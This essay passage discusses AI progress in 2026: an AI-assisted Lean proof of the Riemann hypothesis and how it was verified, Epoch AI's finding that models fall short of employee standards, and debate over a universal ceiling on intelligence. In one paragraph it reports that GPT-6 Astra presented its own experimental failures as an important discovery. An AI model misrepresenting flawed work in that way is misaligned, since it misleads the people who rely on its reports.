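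### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of autumn 2026 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and tightly limits the error in a standard formula for estimating the number of primes below a given number. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate is off by at most 1.1 million. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on November 20. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

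A computer-checked proof is only useful if it proves the right statement, so volunteers tested that separately. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched the vetted statement, and several separately written programs accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the proof relies on only the three axioms that Lean users normally allow.

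Alpöge did part of the work. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. The argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's simple proof of a related result in which functions replace whole numbers. The central trick in Stepanov's proof has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested replacing it with a very long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and made many other suggestions that amazed Alpöge. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

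The timeline in his letter runs from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to a proof of the more general hypothesis on November 16. Shortly before the release, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their hardest mental activity.

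The proof also bears on the dispute between Deutsch and his critics, because no person yet understands it. Reading the code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

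That may soon change, since Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly. In October an AI system had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof. Deutsch could take this as support, since people did understand what the machine found. But understanding a proof is much easier than finding it, and the gap between AI and humans in finding proofs is already large.

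### Failing an employee's standard

The same generation of AI models still falls short in ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Yet one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had just set a record on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

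An earlier round in October shows the mistakes more clearly. It covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities, when any careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

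The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and worse on tasks that needed judgement, as one would expect if training improves whatever is easy to score. The standard is also demanding, because a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task entirely. Many intelligent people without the staff's experience would also fall short of that standard. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

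Epoch's results mean that no current system clearly outperforms people across a wide range of environments, which would be needed to refute a universal ceiling on intelligence outright. But the results are poor evidence for such a ceiling, because it should stop machines near the human level in every field, and these models are far above that level in parts of mathematics and below it in planning a small study. That unevenness looks more like the result of differences in training than of a common limit.

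### Human teachers and large scale

Someone could accept the mathematical results and still doubt that they reveal much about intelligence. AI models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so perhaps they only recombine what people already know and outdo people through the quantity of their work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this description in some ways. It builds on Stepanov's method, starts from a point that a mathematician chose, and is longer than any human proof. Someone had earlier asked Claude to settle the hypothesis, and it found a lesser result on the same subject. Anthropic described this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

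But mathematicians also learn nearly everything they know from other people. If learning from others limited a mind to their level, no student could surpass a teacher. The Riemann proof was not in anything the model had read. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof of it uses a completely new construction. Machines can also learn without human examples in some fields. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself and beat the strongest existing program. A proof checker gives feedback about as reliable as the result of a chess game, so progress in mathematics need not stop where human knowledge does.

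A machine that succeeds by trying more ideas than people could does not necessarily reason better at each step, and it may learn much less from each example. But human mathematicians have had scale too, with generations of experts working on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. If a larger machine can solve problems that no group of people could, the limit on human thinking does not apply to every mind, even if size is the machine's only advantage.
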